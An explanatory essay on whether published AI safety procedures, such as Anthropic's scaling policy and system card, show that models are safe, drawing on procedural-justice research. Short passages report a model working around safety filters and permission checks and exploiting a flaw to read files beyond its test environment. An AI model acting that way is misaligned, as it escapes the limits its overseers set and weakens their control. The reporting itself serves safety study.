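# Procedural Transparency and Outcome Verification in AI Safety Decisions

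## Procedures, evidence and outcomes in AI safety decisions

Procedural transparency means publishing an organisation's rules for making a decision, who decides, the steps they take and the reasons they give. In AI safety, the decision is usually whether a company should release a new AI model, either to the public or only to its own staff, or hold it back. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was the first developer to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

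This openness does not necessarily make models safer. A company can release a dangerous model after describing its procedure in full, and a model can be harmless even if its developer is secretive. Publishing the procedure, publishing the evidence and checking how the model behaves are also three different things. One release from 2026 illustrates the differences.

### One release decision in outline

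In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) with the model. A system card is a company's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. This one's pages on chemical and biological weapons are a good guide to how AI safety decisions are made.

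A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind.

Experts in biology and chemistry red-teamed the model by trying to get dangerous help from it. They scored that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two automated tests of long virology tasks. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In a planning exercise on a crop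 disease, teams of general microbiologists using the model did nearly as well as teams with plant-disease specialists, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure.

Anthropic decided that the model might cross CB-1 and treated it as though it did, keeping the matching safeguards. It decided that the model did not cross CB-2, because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it made errors that take an expert to catch. CB-2 is defined in words, and Anthropic did not rely on any single score to decide whether the model crossed it. Some evidence, most of all the planning exercise, suggested that it did, and Anthropic held its conclusion "with some uncertainty".

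Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, and that officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They report afterwards to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a part in the company's governance. If Anthropic finds that a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did, its regular risk reports, which the same two people approve, must also cover that model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that, across the industry, outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about public releases, even though internal use often comes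 first.

### Procedure, evidence and outcome

The policy and the card provide a fair amount of procedural transparency. They state the thresholds, the order of the steps, who decides and on what grounds.

Evidence transparency is publishing the data and methods behind a safety conclusion so that outsiders can judge it. The card supplies some of this evidence, including the scoring scales, the experts' individual ratings and results that fit poorly with the conclusion. But Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and outsiders may be unable to repeat them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at a Norwegian laboratory, examined the card for an earlier model in the series. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of that model's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods,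 very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. It found similar limits at OpenAI and Google.

Outcome verification means checking, through tests or records of what happened, whether a system is as safe as its maker claims. It can happen without evidence transparency, as when an outside tester checks a model privately and publishes only a verdict.

In the autumn of 2026, the public learned a lot about the procedure of an outside assessment of Anthropic but saw little of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. The terms appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its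 findings depended on that material. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be a good reason, since helping rivals build stronger models faster could add to the danger. But readers who know who did the assessment, on what terms and what they concluded still have to trust that the evidence supports the conclusions.

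The published procedure was useful in this case because it gave outsiders a rule to apply. Anthropic had made public its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly that AI capabilities improve at twice their earlier pace and that AI's own research work is a plausible cause. Its September card put the new model below that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from the public version and Anthropic's rule that the company already appeared to be over the threshold. Outsiders cannot settle who is right without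 the redacted evidence.

Records of what happened can weaken a conclusion that seemed well supported. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The company had come to trust those arguments a little less. The article's headline also illustrates that even a complete description of the filters does not show whether they were switched on.

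Anthropic has also committed to commissioning a third-party review of its conduct about once a year. Under the policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it every year and still release an unsafe model.

### Rawls's three cases

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways that a procedure can relate to a just result. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) apply this distinction to AI in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*.

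Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure certain to reach it. The usual example is dividing a cake into equal shares. Whoever cuts the cake takes the last piece, so they do best by cutting evenly.

In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome, but no procedure is certain to meet it. For example, a criminal trial should convict the guilty and only the guilty, but even a well-run court sometimes gets this wrong.

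In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for the right result, and whatever result a fair procedure produces is right. If people enter a lottery freely and the draw is fair, the winner is entitled to the prize. The draw must actually take place, so nobody can claim the prize by showing that a fair draw might have picked them.

A procedure for judging a model's safety can be followed correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Whether Mythos 5.1 could give a novice decisive help with a weapon is a matter of fact, and signing or publishing an assessment doesn't change it. Tests can overestimate or underestimate this ability. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grading in one of its biology tests may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not. Some versions of the model also refused dangerous tasks during testing, which can make a model look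 less capable than it is. Anthropic used a version without the usual safeguards to reduce this problem, but that version still occasionally refused.

A little arithmetic shows what follows. Call the share of proposed releases that are unsafe *u*, the share of those that the procedure stops or corrects its catch rate *c*, and the share of safe releases that it stops by mistake *f*. Then the chance that an approved model is unsafe is

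u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

Suppose one proposed model in ten is unsafe and the procedure wrongly stops one safe model in ten. If the procedure catches 80% of unsafe models, about 2.4% of approved models are unsafe. If it catches only 20%, the figure is about 9%, compared with 10% if every model were approved. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. Both procedures could have the same steps, officers and published policy, so a reader of the policy could not tell them apart.

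How much risk a company may impose on other people is a different kind of question, and partly one of pure procedural justice, because no experiment can determine the acceptable chance of a catastrophe. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets that number rather than the airlines and manufacturers. AI developers mostly set it for their own models, though Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties would probably be best placed to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. As with the lottery, it also matters that the fair procedure is actually carried out, so a company cannot settle the matter by reasoning that the public would have agreed if asked.

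A fair procedure only partly settles the question, because some answers are wrong however people reach them. If a majority voted under fair rules to impose a deadly risk on a minority, it would still wrong that minority. People who consent to a risk based on a badly mistaken estimate have not consented to the risk they actually face.

### Two justifications for fair procedure

Rawls's cases bear on why procedure matters. On the outcome-based view, a procedure is good to the extent that it produces the right results. Public comment on a release is then worth having if it reveals overlooked dangers, but unnecessary if a closed panel of experts would find more. Wielinga and Buijsman object that this view leaves the inclusion of affected people permanently up for debate, since some other arrangement might always perform better.

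Wielinga and Buijsman prefer a relational view, on which a fair procedure also matters because of how it treats people. Drawing on the philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, they argue that an authority that listens to people shows them that they have standing in the community, while one that ignores them undercuts their self-respect. Voice, the chance to state one's case to a decision-maker, therefore has value even when it doesn't change the decision. Respectful treatment can sometimes matter more than reaching the best available outcome, but Wielinga and Buijsman do not think a fair procedure is enough by itself, because the outcome must also be consistent with treating people decently.

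The two views are compatible, and each seems right about a different part of a release decision. The outcome-based view fits the question of whether a model is dangerous, and the relational view fits the question of who gets a say in running the risk. It is a mistake for a company to treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other, for instance by citing a public consultation as evidence that a model is safe.

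Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to decide. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those affected that the decision-maker has that right and that they should obey or trust it. Safety is separate from both because it concerns only the harm the model will do. A regulator with full legal authority and wide public trust could approve a dangerous model by honest mistake, and a company with no mandate could be correct that its model is harmless.

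Perceptions of fairness can also change even when the outcome does not. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting the group discuss and alter the division did, although 80% of the groups altered nothing. Perhaps people valued being heard, or perhaps they had satisfied themselves that the division was already the best one available, which would be a limited form of outcome verification.

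### How far to rely on procedure

The best argument for relying on procedure is that nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a model would cause one. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare. If each release carries an independent chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of *n* releases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a *p* of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean releases. No developer will have that many, and each new model differs from the last anyway. Society therefore has to judge a release decision before the outcome is known, by whether the right people asked the right questions and stopped when they said they would. A rule that a company publishes in advance also gives its staff and critics a standard to hold it to when a launch date is close.

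However, following a procedure does not guarantee any particular catch rate, and an orderly procedure can make people feel safer than they are. Ziosi and colleagues raise this worry about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and it may give false assurance about the rare, severe failures that matter most. Writing out the reasoning does not guarantee that it is good, either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

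Published thresholds can also be less definite than they look. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these cards at length, complained about the one for the model's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, and that readers cannot tell what higher score would have triggered CB-2. He added that most of the resulting decisions are good, and he agreed with the company about CB-2.

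Companies also write their own rules and can change them. Anthropic's first framework included a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It makes the serious argument that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. But the episode shows that competition limits how far a self-imposed procedure can bind a company.

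The argument from catastrophe is right that somebody must decide before the worst can happen. That does not mean a description of the steps can replace evidence, because lesser outcomes can be observed long before the worst one. In its September card, Anthropic reported that the model had worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the internal uses it monitored, and that an outside partner had seen it exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. It is uncertain how well small failures predict large ones, but they provide direct evidence of how the model behaves, which a flow chart of the approval process does not.

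### Research ethics committees as a comparison

AI release decisions have only a few years of history, but research ethics committees have done a similar job for much longer. These committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, must approve a study on human participants before it starts. Congress wrote them into law in 1974. Their members judge a written plan in advance, and the risk falls mainly on people other than those who propose it. They face the same mixture of questions: whether the study will hurt anyone, which is an imperfect case, and whether the participants have a fair say in bearing the risk, which is partly a pure one. After half a century, researchers can study how committees reach their decisions and what happens to the participants, though how much protection the review gives is still disputed. The comparison is limited because members of the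 public exposed to a new model do not individually give or refuse consent, as study participants usually do. Ethics committees also keep investigators from voting on their own studies, whereas Anthropic's chief executive helps decide on the company's own models.

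## Why people accept decisions made by fair procedures

Ethics committees and AI companies both ask people to accept decisions that few outsiders can check. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people accept such decisions, mostly in courts, workplaces and encounters with the police. Their main finding, the fair process effect, is that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, if they think the process was fair. In a review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun (2005) counted almost 700 articles with "procedural justice" in the abstract.

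MacCoun had seen the effect in New Jersey, which in the 1980s introduced short, informal arbitration hearings for car accident claims worth up to $15,000. Cases took longer to end, not less time as officials had expected, because many people who would otherwise have settled privately went to a hearing. The share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants said telling their side of the story mattered more than winning or keeping costs down.

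### Control over the process and control over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research and distinguished two kinds of control that parties to a dispute can have. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears, while decision control is the power to shape the result directly. In bargaining, the parties keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control to a third party but can still refuse the result. In an adversarial trial, they give up decision control but keep process control because each side presents its own case. In a purely inquisitorial procedure, a neutral official both investigates and decides, so the parties have neither kind of control.

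Thibaut and Walker (1975) asked American students to imagine conflicts and several ways of settling them. They left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge" so that the students would not simply pick the system they knew. A strong majority chose the adversarial procedure as the fairest. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, though people in Asian countries tended to divide their support between adversarial procedures and mediation. The wider research programme put students into simulated disputes and varied the strength of the evidence, the bias of the decision-maker and the verdict. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) summarise the finding that different procedures produced quite different fairness ratings whatever the outcome.

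Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because it let them try to influence decisions they could not make themselves.

Thibaut and Walker also examined how each procedure affected the evidence, which later researchers mostly neglected. When each side had its own representative, the decision-maker heard a more lopsided selection of the available facts than when a neutral third party gathered them. The procedure people thought fairest was therefore worse, in this respect, at conveying the truth. They concluded that inquisitorial procedures suit disputes about what is true and adversarial ones suit conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly, and a release decision involves both kinds (roughly Rawls's imperfect and pure cases).

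### Leventhal's six criteria

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. Each applies to a release decision:

- Consistency means applying the same rules to everyone and over time. A company would hold the model it most needs to sell to the same thresholds as any other.
- Bias suppression means keeping the decision-maker's own interests and preconceptions out of the decision. This is hard when the people approving a release run the company that profits from it.
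- Accuracy means relying on good information. The tests would have to bring out what the model can really do, including when it tends to refuse dangerous tasks.
- Correctability means that someone can reverse a mistake. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot call back copies that other people have downloaded.
- Representativeness means taking account of the concerns of everyone affected. For a widely used model that includes people who never use it, and a company can consult only a few of them.
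- Ethicality means respecting ordinary moral standards. A company would violate it by misleading outside testers about which version they had, or by punishing employees who raised doubts.

Outsiders can check some of these criteria more easily than others. Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy for consistency, but accuracy, which probably affects the catch rate most, is much harder to judge without the underlying data.

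### Speaking after the decision

If people value having a say only because it might get them a better result, they should not value it once the decision is final. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in an experiment published in 1990. Students worked on a task for which the experimenter set a performance goal. One group could give their opinions before the experimenter set the goal, a second group only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and a third group not at all.

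Students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say. The students who spoke afterwards could not have influenced the goal, but they still rated the procedure fairer than the silent group did, so being heard made it seem fairer by itself. The chance of influence also mattered, since the students who spoke beforehand gave the higher ratings of the two groups who spoke.

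This is a cleaner test of voice than the experiment by Lee and colleagues described earlier, because the groups in that experiment could change the result.

Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler explained the result by proposing that people use procedures to judge their place in a group. On their account, people look for signs that the authority is neutral, can be trusted and regards them as full members. A polite hearing provides these signs even when it does not change the decision. Lind, Tyler and Huo found some support for this in studies that included American and Japanese students. Participants' judgements about their relationship with the decision-maker appeared to explain how voice affected fairness ratings, although recognition of a person's status was more closely linked to fairness among the Americans.

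*Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting, found that voice made a procedure seem fairer by giving workers control, but did not confirm a separate benefit from simply expressing one's views. A survey of that size could easily miss a modest effect, and the 1990 experiment is better evidence about cause because the researchers controlled who spoke and when. Still, the effect may be smaller in ordinary workplaces than in the laboratory.

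An AI company could therefore consult the public after deciding on a release and still seem fairer than one that consulted nobody. Participants' satisfaction would be poor evidence that the company had used their input.

### Judging an unknown outcome by the procedure

People often have little idea whether they got a fair outcome from a decision. An employee who gets a bonus of $1,000 may be pleased until she learns that her colleagues got $3,000. If she cannot find out what they got, she may judge her bonus by how her manager treated her.

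van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know*, studied this kind of situation. van den Bos and Hulst (2016), in *On Experiments in Empirical Legal Research*, explain the design. Participants received an outcome from an authority. The experimenters let some of them give an opinion first and gave others no such chance. Separately, they told some participants what comparable people had received and kept others in the dark. Voice made people more satisfied with their outcome when they did not know how others had done. When they did know, they judged the outcome by comparison and voice had no significant effect.

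Lind and van den Bos developed this into fairness heuristic theory. Living in society requires people to give others power over them, which leaves them open to exploitation. They want to know whether an authority means well, and they use whatever information they have, judging by the procedure when they don't know the outcome and by the outcome when they don't know the procedure. In further experiments by the same researchers, which fitted this account, voice mattered less when people already knew whether they could trust the authority, and less when they learned the outcome before the procedure. MacCoun adds that procedure rarely stopped mattering altogether in this research, and that nearly all the direct tests were done in laboratories.

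The public is in a similar position when an AI company judges its new model acceptably safe. People cannot compare the risk with what a different decision would have brought. The participants in these experiments at least knew what they had received, but the public does not know its own outcome, because a risk is usually invisible until something goes wrong. People can see the policy, the system card and perhaps the names of those who approved the release. If the theory applies here, many will use these to judge the model itself. The theory also predicts that people would rely less on the procedure if they first saw independent test results or a record of incidents.

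When people have independent knowledge of the right answer, a fair procedure can have no effect on whether they accept a decision. MacCoun describes work by Linda Skitka and a colleague in which due process affected people's opinion of a verdict when the case was ambiguous. When people had separate evidence that the defendant was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been.

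Some later findings suggest that a company could have trouble exploiting this. *Procedural justice in authority relations* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke, 2007) reports two experiments in which having a say influenced people less when they depended heavily on an authority's decision. The paper suggests that such people assume the authority may ignore them. If the public feels that dependent on AI companies, a consultation may reassure it less than other experiments imply.

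Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues found across three studies, in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship*, that existing trust also changes how procedure and outcome together affect people's reactions. People who trusted an authority reacted especially badly when a poor outcome followed an unfair procedure, while people who distrusted it reacted especially well when a good outcome followed a fair one. So a fair procedure may do little to improve reactions to a distrusted company unless the results are also good.

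### Tyler on legitimacy and compliance

Tyler turned these findings into a theory of why people obey the law. No free society can watch everyone, so most obedience has to be voluntary. Tyler calls an authority legitimate if people feel obliged to follow its decisions even when they would gain by disobeying. He argues that fair treatment makes an authority seem legitimate, and that legitimacy leads people to accept and comply with its decisions.

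He tested this by interviewing the same group of people in the Chicago area twice. Those who thought the police and courts were fairer at the first interview tended to comply more with the law later. This link was stronger than the one from early compliance to later opinions, which suggests that perceived fairness came first. Similarly, a reanalysis of data from a domestic violence experiment in Milwaukee found that whether suspects felt the police had treated them unfairly predicted later violence better than whether the police had arrested them.

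Fair procedures may affect what people do much less than what they think. Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with legal authorities and reported standardised coefficients, where zero means no association. The coefficients for accepting the authority's decision were 0.46 for trustworthiness, 0.32 for fair treatment and 0.09 for a fair outcome. The coefficients for compliance were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07 respectively. Tyler and Huo's explanation is that fear of punishment can also make people comply.

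The political scientist James Gibson questioned whether fair procedures make an institution seem legitimate, arguing that people who already consider it legitimate then judge its procedures fair. In a 1987 national survey, he found correlations of 0.42 between fairness and legitimacy and 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but only an insignificant 0.05 between fairness and acceptance. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the correlation between fairness and acceptance should be about 0.06 (0.42 × 0.15). This plausibly explains the missing direct link, but it cannot show which belief came first. MacCoun thinks that Tyler's interpretation is sound and that fairness and legitimacy almost surely affect each other.

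More recent experimental evidence supports the effect of procedure but suggests that it has limits. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. The gain in trust was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among people who attributed their outcome largely to external causes. A better procedure might likewise do little to increase trust among people who believe that commercial rivalry determines when AI models are released.

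AI companies do not give the public orders, so accepting their decisions means using their products, tolerating the risks and not interfering. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, note that firms which people consider legitimate have more freedom in their decisions and face less public and political interference. This benefits a company even when its judgement is bad and interference might have prevented some harm.

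### Fair procedure as a way of pacifying people

Critics of this research worry that the powerful can use its findings to keep people quiet. MacCoun's review discusses this charge at length. Those who make it often invoke "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people ignorant of how those institutions really work. An authority can easily provide courtesy and a hearing, and people who receive them may stop asking whether the result is just. In 1952, the sociologist Erving Goffman described something similar among confidence tricksters, who "cool the mark out" by helping the victim accept the loss and go home quietly.

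MacCoun gives an example from research on injury claims. Lawyers had agreed on a settlement without their clients present, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

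Lind and colleagues interviewed 996 people who had been fired or laid off and found that how the employer had treated them during the dismissal was the strongest correlate of whether they sued, stronger than the amount they could expect to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by treating people in a way they considered honest and respectful. Some of those savings would come from avoiding lawsuits that would have failed, but some might come from people with good claims not pursuing them.

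One defense of the research is that its leading figures saw the danger early. Tyler co-wrote a 1986 article arguing that people learn to focus on their chance to speak and overlook how little control they have. He has also said that his theory describes when people defer to authority, not whether they should. The researchers were therefore not naive about the danger, but their awareness does not reduce it.

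A better reply is that respectful treatment has real value, and that it is condescending of critics to tell people they should care only about results. The evidence here is mixed. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one that would get them the best outcome, but after the outcome they judged the procedure by how they had been treated. They may have been making peace with what they could not change. Or experience may have taught them what they cared about, and they had earlier overestimated their own selfishness. Many psychologists regard adjusting to what one cannot change as a sign of health. Tyler and others add that a society with scarce resources and conflicting interests needs some way for people to lose without fighting.

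The woman in the empty courtroom presumably knew how much money she was accepting, so she could weigh it against the satisfaction of being heard. Members of the public reassured by a company's procedure do not know what risk they are accepting.

MacCoun suggests that researchers can study the problem without first agreeing on what a just outcome is, by comparing what people believe a procedure does with what it actually does. If people think their comments influenced a decision, the record may show whether those comments did. For AI models, this requires measuring trust and safety separately.

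*Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), on criminal law, distinguishes a system's legitimacy, which comes from fair procedures, from its moral credibility, which comes from a reputation for just results. It concludes that moral credibility should come first in the uncommon cases where a system can effectively pursue only one. But a reputation for good results is still a perception, and a company could gain that reputation through luck.

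### A randomised trial with police officers

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory is correlational, but Weisburd, Telep and colleagues ran a randomised trial in three American cities, reported in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022). They randomly assigned 120 crime hot spots (small areas with a lot of crime) and 28 police officers to either a procedural justice condition or a standard one. Officers in the procedural justice condition took an intensive five-day course on letting people speak, showing neutrality, treating people with respect and demonstrating trustworthy motives.

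The trial lasted about nine months on average in each city, according to the National Policing Institute's *Intensive specialized training of police officers leads to reduced crime*. The researchers questioned officers about their attitudes, observed them at work, counted arrests, surveyed households before and after the trial, and took crime figures from official reports.

Weisburd and colleagues found that the training led officers to treat people more fairly and make many fewer arrests. Crime incidents fell by 14% in the trained officers' hot spots relative to the standard ones. Residents there were significantly less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force.

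Residents of the two sets of hot spots, however, did not differ significantly in how legitimate or procedurally fair they considered the police.

This result does not fit easily with Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment increases legitimacy and legitimacy leads people to obey the law. The trial found fairer treatment and less crime but did not detect a rise in legitimacy. The household surveys may have reached too few people who had dealt with the trained officers, or the change in legitimacy may have been too small to detect. Better policing may instead have reduced crime in some other way. With only 28 officers, a few unusually good or bad ones could also have affected the results. Because the trial measured both legitimacy and crime, researchers could see the fall in crime without assuming that legitimacy had risen.

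The officers' training changed what they did on the street, whereas a company can publish a description of its procedure without changing how it makes decisions.

### Which safeguards make algorithmic decisions seem legitimate

Martin and Waldman tested whether the safeguards that companies and lawmakers favour make firms' algorithmic decisions seem legitimate. They ran nine online surveys in the United States, each with 384 to 538 respondents. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions, such as which advertisements a person sees, whom a shop hires or whether an insurer pays a claim. The researchers randomly varied the details, including whether the result was good or bad for the person affected and whether the program had used an arbitrary factor (the day of the week) or a morally dubious one (race). Respondents used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how far they agreed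 that each decision was legitimate.

Some descriptions also mentioned a safeguard. When the descriptions gave no outcome, a right of appeal to a review board raised the average rating by 4.5 points compared with only notifying people that a program had made the decision. The other safeguards lowered the rating relative to notification: an annual outside audit by 3.0 points, a professional overseeing the system by 6.5 and an impact assessment by 6.6. Martin and Waldman had expected stronger safeguards to help.

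The result for audits varied across surveys. In the survey that also gave outcomes, an audit raised the rating by about 3 points compared with notification, and an appeal by 8.3. In the surveys that also disclosed the use of race or the day of the week, no safeguard differed reliably from notification.

Outcomes and reasons made much larger differences, as the average ratings show:

| What the description included | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
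|---|---|---|
| The decision and its outcome | 33.2 | −4.1 |
| The same, with a right of appeal | 35.8 | 17.9 |
| The decision and its outcome, with race as a factor | −34.2 | −43.6 |
| The same, with a right of appeal | −24.6 | −33.2 |

An appeal raised people's rating of a bad outcome by about 22 points, another example of the fair process effect, but made almost no difference to their rating of a good one. People still rated a bad outcome with an appeal below a good outcome without one. When the decision used race, they saw even a good outcome as illegitimate, and an appeal improved their view only a little.

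Wielinga and Buijsman point out that the surveys asked about single decisions. Respondents may have objected to bad reasons because they expected such reasons to lead to more wrong decisions overall, which would mean they cared about outcomes.

Many of the descriptions told respondents how the decision had turned out, which the public usually doesn't know about a release decision. Fairness heuristic theory suggests that procedure matters less when people know the outcome. Respondents also rated algorithms lower for more important decisions. In the survey that described only the type of decision, they rated hiring and insurance decisions 47 points lower than decisions about music and advertisements. None of the decisions was about releasing a model, so these numbers do not apply directly to release decisions.

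An appeal may have done best because it gives people a way to change a bad result, which is close to what Leventhal meant by correctability. An audit or impact assessment doesn't let the person affected do anything about the result. Respondents also learned only that the firm had commissioned an audit or completed an assessment, not what it found. The surveys therefore measured the effect of announcing a check, and people might respond quite differently to its results.

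## When an open procedure changes the decision

An organisation that publishes how it decides may start to decide differently. This matters more for safety than how people feel about the procedure, because only a change in the decisions can raise the catch rate.

Openness could improve a decision in several ways. Someone who reads the reasoning may spot a mistake, people who expect others to read their arguments may prepare better, and a rule announced in advance is harder to drop when it becomes inconvenient. But reviewers who rely on the same faulty data as the decision-makers will miss the same errors, people under observation may keep their doubts to themselves, and an organisation can publish a rule and carry on as before. Researchers have studied all of these effects, mostly outside AI.

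### More reviewers, same evidence

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out the case for having several reviewers. Suppose the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is right more often than not. His jury theorem shows that the majority is then right more often than any one member, and that its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

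Take five reviewers who must say whether a model is safe, each of them right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, but reviewers of an AI model usually read the same test results. Suppose those results are misleading in one case in five, perhaps because the tests failed to bring out a dangerous ability, and each reviewer is right only 30% of the time in those cases. The majority is then right in about 16% of the misleading cases and 84% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 70%. Adding reviewers helps a little at first, but no number of them can raise accuracy above 80%, because even a very large group is almost always wrong when the results are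 misleading.

| Reviewers | Independent errors | Evidence misleads 1 time in 5 | Evidence misleads 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% | 84% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 80% | nearly 90% |

With these numbers, a panel of five gains more from halving the share of misleading evidence than from adding six members. Shared evidence also makes agreement less reassuring. A unanimous panel of five is right about 99% of the time if its members are independent, but only 79% of the time if they share evidence that misleads one time in five.

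The real numbers for AI reviews are unknown, and real reviewers also talk to each other. Discussion can bring out a fact that only one person knew, but it can also make the panel less accurate. If four reviewers follow whoever speaks first, the panel is no more accurate than that person. Still, the model shows why readers can learn little about accuracy from a published list of reviewers. Publishing the evidence helps more if an outsider can find the flaw in it, and a new test helps still more if it fails in different ways from the old ones.

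### Having to explain yourself

Psychologists have run many experiments on accountability, usually by telling some participants that they will have to justify their answers and letting others answer in private. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this work in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be interested in how people reasoned, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

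The benefit tends to disappear when those conditions change. People who know what the audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it, and those who have already committed to a position look for arguments that they were right. Even under good conditions, extra thought does not supply missing knowledge, and it can make judgments worse. In some experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account.

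Staff writing a system card know which answer their employer would prefer. If they start writing after the company has mostly settled on a release, they are also defending a decision. They have more reason to look for problems if they know from the start of testing that informed critics will read the card.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) applied the same research to American spy agencies, which faced demands for more accountability after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It recommended testing any such reform in controlled field trials to find out whether the good effects outweighed the bad.

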